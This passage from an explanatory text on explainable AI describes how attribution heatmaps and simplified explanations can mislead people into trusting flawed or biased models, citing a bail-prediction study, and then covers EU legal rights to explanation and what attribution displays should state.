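A company may want heatmaps for reasons other than improving decisions, such as marketing. A tidy highlight over the lungs makes a diagnostic product look careful, but a few such pictures in a brochure give buyers no information about the cases where it fails. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation made people trust an AI more.

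Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, measured how much a misleading explanation can raise trust in a bad model. They first asked 47 law students which information a model should use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court, and most objected to race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not jail terms or failures to appear.

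Next, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of three simplified explanations of the model, and said whether they would trust it enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with the wanted features but not race or gender | 88% |

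All three explanations matched the model's output in at least 97% of test cases. This did not prevent them from being misleading, because features correlated with race and gender can stand in for them. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups are too large to be due to chance.

These explanations were lists of rules rather than attributions, but a team showing heatmaps can mislead people in a similar way. This can happen unintentionally, because attribution methods often disagree and someone has to choose between them. Suppose a faulty model's heatmap has a 30% chance of looking sensible under any one method. If a designer tries five methods and their results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one heatmap will look sensible. Related methods tend to agree, so the real figure would be lower, but choosing the most sensible heatmap still favors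 plausibility over faithfulness.

A team can avoid choosing whichever settings produce the most convincing heatmaps by fixing the method, baseline and colour scale before looking at any results, then using them for every output. A buyer can ask for heatmaps of a random sample of the product's errors. Developers can also alter a model to make its attributions look acceptable while its decisions stay discriminatory, so auditors should test the decisions directly.

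### What the law asks for

European law gives some people affected by a decision, such as loan applicants, a right to an explanation, but not the loan officer using the model.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to such automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The court held that they must receive a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must let an authority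 or court weigh that claim against the person's rights.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit and hiring, even when a person makes the final decision. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organization using the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

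The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under *Article 113*, the Act now applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. Article 86 isn't one of them, so the right appears to be in force. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so it's somewhat unclear what a person can demand before then.

Neither the ruling nor Article 86 requires or forbids attribution scores, but a bare list of scores would probably fall short of both. SHAP scores can help identify the main elements of a decision, but a bank would have to rerun the model to provide the kind of information the court suggested, such as how a different income or address would have changed the decision. Scores also can't show the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could overrule it and what else the officer considered.

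### What the display should state

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that researchers should report with any attribution. Most are too technical to show users, but a few determine what the colours mean. The captions below are examples for a photograph classifier and a loan model.

| Item | Photograph with a heatmap | Loan application with bars |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | The score for "nurse" | The estimated risk of default |
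| Method | Grad-CAM | SHAP |
| Baseline | None | The average of 1,000 past applications |
| Meaning of the colours | Red marks the areas that counted most towards "nurse" in this photograph | Orange bars raise the estimate above the average, and blue bars lower it |
| What they don't show | Whether the label is right, or what it was about the area that counted | What would happen if a value changed, or why people default |

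The words "in this photograph" matter because software often rescales each heatmap so that its highest score is bright red. A heatmap whose scores are all close to zero then looks as vivid as one with large scores. Using one scale for all photographs, or showing the class score beside each heatmap, helps keep this from misleading users. The caption should also mention if the display hides negative scores, since users may otherwise assume there was no evidence against the label.

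The last row is meant to prevent errors that Sarpong and Commey found even in published research, such as reading a score as how much the output would change if the feature rose by one unit. But a caution may not be enough. Lakkaraju and Bastani told every student beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, and 88% of those who saw the most misleading explanation still trusted the model.
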